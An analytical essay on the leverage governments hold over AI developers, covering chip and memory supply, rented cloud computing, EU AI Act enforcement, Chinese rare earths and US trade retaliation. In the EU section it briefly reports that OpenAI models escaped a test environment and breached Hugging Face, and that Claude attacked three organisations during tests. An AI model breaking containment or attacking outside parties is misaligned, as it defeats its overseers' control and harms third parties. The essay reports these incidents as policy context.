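Chinese laboratories are the most exposed, and memory may limit them even more than processors do. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Nearly all of it comes from South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which wants stricter export controls, cites an estimate that China's own memory production in 2026 would be enough for about 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which together have roughly the computing power of 55,000 Nvidia B300s.

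Imports could add more than that. After Washington began licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, Beijing approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the committee cites reports that over 400,000 chips could reach China's leading AI companies. An H200 is at least as fast as a 910C, so these companies have a lot to lose if Washington stops granting licences. They could instead use Huawei's chips, which are scarce, or smuggled ones, which cost more and come without reliable servicing.

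The 2026 shortage also means that suppliers lose less money by dropping a customer. Huawei's American suppliers lost sales they couldn't replace when the US government cut the company off. But all three makers of high-bandwidth memory have warned that demand in 2026 exceeds supply, and the lines where TSMC packages memory with processors are also full. A supplier that has to refuse one AI company can therefore sell the same parts to another almost immediately. The refused company has to find another seller with parts to spare.

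Cutting off chipmaking machines takes years to affect an AI laboratory, longer than cutting off any other input. The United States and the Netherlands have kept the most advanced lithography machines out of China since 2019. The committee says China still can't produce 5-nanometre chips at scale, and regards this as proof that country-wide controls work. But Chinese chipmakers could still buy older machines, and the country spent $38 billion with the main foreign toolmakers in 2024. Some factories have reportedly upgraded their older machines with second-hand parts and help from independent engineers. Chinese toolmakers supplied 35 per cent of the equipment used in the country in 2025, up from 25 per cent a year earlier. Because a ban on tools is slow and affects every laboratory in a country, it is a poor way to make a demand of one company.

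### Rented computing

A cloud provider can close a customer's account in a day. A customer that has saved its partly trained model elsewhere can resume training with another provider, but only if that provider has thousands of advanced chips free.

Chinese companies rent many of their best chips abroad because American export controls restrict where chips go, not who uses them over the internet. Alibaba reportedly trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres. ByteDance reportedly arranged to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion. The House committee wants Congress to give BIS the power to restrict remote access. An asset freeze could already stop American cloud companies from serving a particular developer, and Malaysia's government could tell data centres on its territory to refuse service too. Malaysia would probably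 resist pressure to do so because it trades heavily with both the United States and China, but it doesn't depend on ByteDance's models for its own security, as Beijing might.

Rented computing therefore looks like the best of a Chinese laboratory's inputs to target, because it is a large input, it can be cut off quickly, and much of it lies outside the Chinese government's control. But the developer using it can be hard to identify, since it can rent through an intermediary, and providers that want the business may not ask who is behind the order.

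### Money, customers and staff

Frontier developers often need new investment. *Anthropic*, by the investor research site Sacra, puts the company's total funding at $130 billion. Funds controlled by Gulf governments have invested in several American laboratories and could refuse to join the next funding round. But they can't withdraw what they have already invested, because selling their shares only transfers ownership to another investor.

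Foreign investors also might not have much say in how the company is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for a Nasdaq listing, gives an entity formed by its co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A trust with no financial interest in the company can choose most of the directors. A foreign fund could therefore buy a large stake without being able to stop a training run. Chinese laboratories can raise money in Hong Kong and from the state, so losing American investors would probably hurt them less than losing chips.

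Losing foreign customers would hurt American laboratories more than Chinese ones, as two Italian cases show. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. In January 2025 the same authority questioned DeepSeek, which replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered a block, and DeepSeek went on releasing models. OpenAI wanted European customers and could easily meet the authority's demands, whereas DeepSeek had little to lose in Italy because it publishes its models for anyone to download.

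Staff are the easiest people for a government to stop at a border, but stopping them is the least likely to halt a project. Many researchers at American laboratories grew up in China, and a Chinese exit ban could trap one who went home to visit family. That would be terrible for the researcher, but a laboratory with thousands of employees would continue its work.

### The same threat against different developers

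A large American laboratory such as Anthropic or OpenAI sells little except AI, so losing foreign sales leaves it less money for its next model. But its main cloud providers are American, so a foreign government can't close the laboratory's accounts with them.

A technology group such as Alphabet or Meta has far more for a foreign government to threaten. Meta's social networks are blocked in China, yet it took about $18 billion from advertisers based there in 2024, roughly 11 per cent of its revenue. That revenue may be part of why Meta gave up Manus. But such a group can fund its AI research from advertising or software profits, so a foreign ban on its AI products wouldn't stop the research. A foreign government would have to threaten the group's other businesses, which would work only if the group's leaders valued those more than AI, and in 2026 it's far from certain that they do.

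A Chinese laboratory has the opposite weaknesses. It depends on foreign chips and rented computing, but earns little abroad, and Beijing may support it.

A small open-weight developer might consist of twenty people who adapt a larger company's public model, rent all their computing and have perhaps one important investor. An American asset freeze could close its cloud and bank accounts within days, and few governments would do much to rescue it. It seems at least as exposed as any other developer, but another group could repeat its work at little cost, and sanctions can do almost nothing about a model it has already released.

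### Why nobody can recall a published model

A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can switch it off. An open-weight model, once downloaded, runs on any suitable computer without contacting its developer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. If an outside government bankrupted the developer, every existing copy would still work.

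A developer can't take back a model once its weights are online. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them online within about a week. Meta's takedown requests removed only some of the copies.

An outside government could still make a published model harder to use by asking hosting sites to remove it and forbidding its own companies to offer it as a service. The largest models also need a server with several advanced chips, so controls on chips and cloud computing limit how many people can run them. But these measures target users and suppliers, and sanctioning the developer adds little to them. American law may even protect copying the model, because IEEPA doesn't let the president ban trade in "informational materials" such as films and publications, and users could argue that published weights qualify.

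Sanctions can prevent a release only if they take effect before it happens, when outsiders usually know least about the model. Afterwards, they can deprive the developer of what it needs to build a successor. They could also deter other developers from publishing, if those developers have enough to lose.

### What the EU could do to an American laboratory

Many of the most capable AI models come from American laboratories, so a foreign government that feared one of their projects would have to restrain it from outside. Most writing about AI sanctions, however, is based on the assumption that the US government acts and a Chinese company has to respond.

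The EU has the clearest legal power to try to restrain foreign AI companies. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has enforced the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The office can demand documents, test a model and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

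A large laboratory could tolerate the maximum fine of 3 per cent of annual sales, which is about eleven days' revenue. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra. If the fourth quarter only matched it, revenue for the year would be about $50 billion and the maximum fine about $1.5 billion. Alphabet took in just over $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion if the Commission counted the whole group's sales. A company that expects its next model to be worth far more than that could pay the fine and continue the project.

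Losing the EU market would cost a company much more than a fine. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets officials ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a laboratory made a fifth of its sales in the EU, withdrawing would make it lose nearly seven times the maximum fine in sales each year. The AI Office can first hold talks with the company under the same article, and the Commission can then make the company's promises binding and close the matter. This process suits a demand for one specific change, because the company knows what it gets for agreeing.

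The power covers only the sale of models in Europe, though, so a laboratory could withdraw a model there and keep training its successor in California. A current case will test how far the Act applies to work inside a laboratory. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission asked both companies for details in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January.

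The EU's AI Act exempts research. Officials may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but lawyers contest that reading of the Act (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If the lawyers are right, the EU can act against a finished product but has little power over a dangerous project before its release, when an outside government would most want to intervene.

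The AI Office also has to know what is happening inside AI companies. Draft rules would let the Commission inspect a model's source code, weights and hosting systems, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. The Commission wouldn't need Washington's consent, but it would need staff who can understand what they find. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030.

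A withdrawal would also hurt Europe economically, because European businesses would lose a tool that their American competitors could still use. Many would complain to their governments.

### What China and the chip suppliers could do

China can take very little directly from an American AI company. In 2025 it put the American company Illumina on its Unreliable Entity List and barred it from selling gene-sequencing machines in China, where Illumina made about 7 per cent of its sales. A similar ban would cost Anthropic and OpenAI almost nothing, because they don't sell there.

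Rare earths give China more leverage. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply, which manufacturers use in the magnets inside disk drives, motors and chipmaking machines. A cut-off would mostly hurt manufacturers outside AI, so it would work by putting pressure on Washington. Such pressure has worked once. In October 2025 China announced sweeping new limits on rare earth exports. It suspended them the next month in a truce under which Washington temporarily lifted its Entity List rule for subsidiaries, which had restricted Chinese companies. Getting Washington to impose a new restriction on an American laboratory would be harder. Each threat also gives other countries a reason to pay for their own mines and refineries, though these take years to build.

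Taiwan and South Korea could do much more damage in theory. TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's advanced processors, and the two Korean companies make most of the memory. If either government stopped these exports, American laboratories would run short of new chips within months, because no other manufacturer has enough capacity. TSMC's factories in Arizona would replace only part of the lost supply.

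Taiwan and South Korea are very unlikely to withhold chips from American AI companies. North American customers provide about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, and Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter China, while South Korea relies on American troops. They would also struggle to single out one laboratory, because the chips go to companies such as Nvidia and then to cloud providers with many customers. The Netherlands could refuse to supply or service ASML's machines, but this would take a long time to affect AI companies, and TSMC would suffer first.

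The US government has more power over an American AI lab than any foreign government does, and even it doesn't always get what it wants. When Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for foreign adversaries, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Anthropic went to court, and its sales kept growing.

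### How Washington defends its technology companies

A foreign government that acts against an American company must also expect a response from Washington. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later.

The EU has been more stubborn. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States: former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and two leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. DW reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of efforts "to coerce American platforms" into censorship. Another official called Breton the "mastermind" of the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets rules for large online platforms. Nolan (2025),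 in *Trump administration bars 5 prominent Europeans from the U.S*, described the other four as anti-disinformation advocates.

Breton had left office more than a year earlier and couldn't have changed the law, so the bans make more sense as a warning to officials still in office. According to TechRepublic's *US Imposes Visa Bans on Five Europeans*, the department said it might add names if other foreigners did "not reverse course". That gives an AI Office official who hopes to work in California some reason to worry.

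The same month, the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. It named the French AI developer Mistral AI, the software company SAP and others, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Mistral, Europe's best-known AI laboratory, could therefore lose some of its American customers if Europe acted against an American laboratory.

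In April 2026 US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the United States was talking to the European Commission about its Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, "really for the first time ever" (ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026)). In June Trump threatened 100 per cent tariffs on EU countries planning new digital taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

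The European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act on 23 July. The next day Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president impose tariffs over foreign practices that the United States considers unreasonable or discriminatory. He predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said the penalties on American companies would "be entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

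Tariffs could easily cost Europe more than its fines bring in. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so each extra percentage point of tariff would come to more than €5 billion a year, though American buyers would pay part of it. A trade expert quoted in the Chinese business outlet Yicai says the burden could fall on European exporters outside the technology sector (冯, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*). Those exporters would then lobby Brussels to drop the case.

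So far the threats have not stopped the EU from enforcing its laws. It fined Google seven months after the visa bans, and it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic less than three months after Trump's tariff threat. But asking questions risks little, and the Commission will face a harder decision if it has to choose between ordering a model off the market and avoiding a trade war.

In these disputes, Washington has been defending its companies over taxes, competition and speech, and none was about whether an AI model was dangerous. Speech was also Washington's reason for refusing to help France investigate X and Grok. It might react less angrily to a European order that followed a serious accident, especially if American officials were worried about the same model. It might also do less for a laboratory it has quarrelled with, such as Anthropic.

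For each kind of developer, the table lists the tool likely to have the most effect and the most likely reason it would fail.

| Developer | Tool with the most effect | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Large US laboratory | Threat to shut its models out of a major market such as the EU | Washington retaliates, or the laboratory gives up the market and keeps training |
| US technology group | Threat to its other businesses abroad, such as advertising | The group values AI more, or Washington retaliates |
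| Chinese laboratory | Loss of computing rented abroad, combined with refusal of chip licences | Intermediaries hide the customer, and Beijing helps it switch to Chinese chips |
| Small open-weight developer | Asset freeze that closes its cloud and bank accounts before a release | The model is already public, or another group publishes a similar one |
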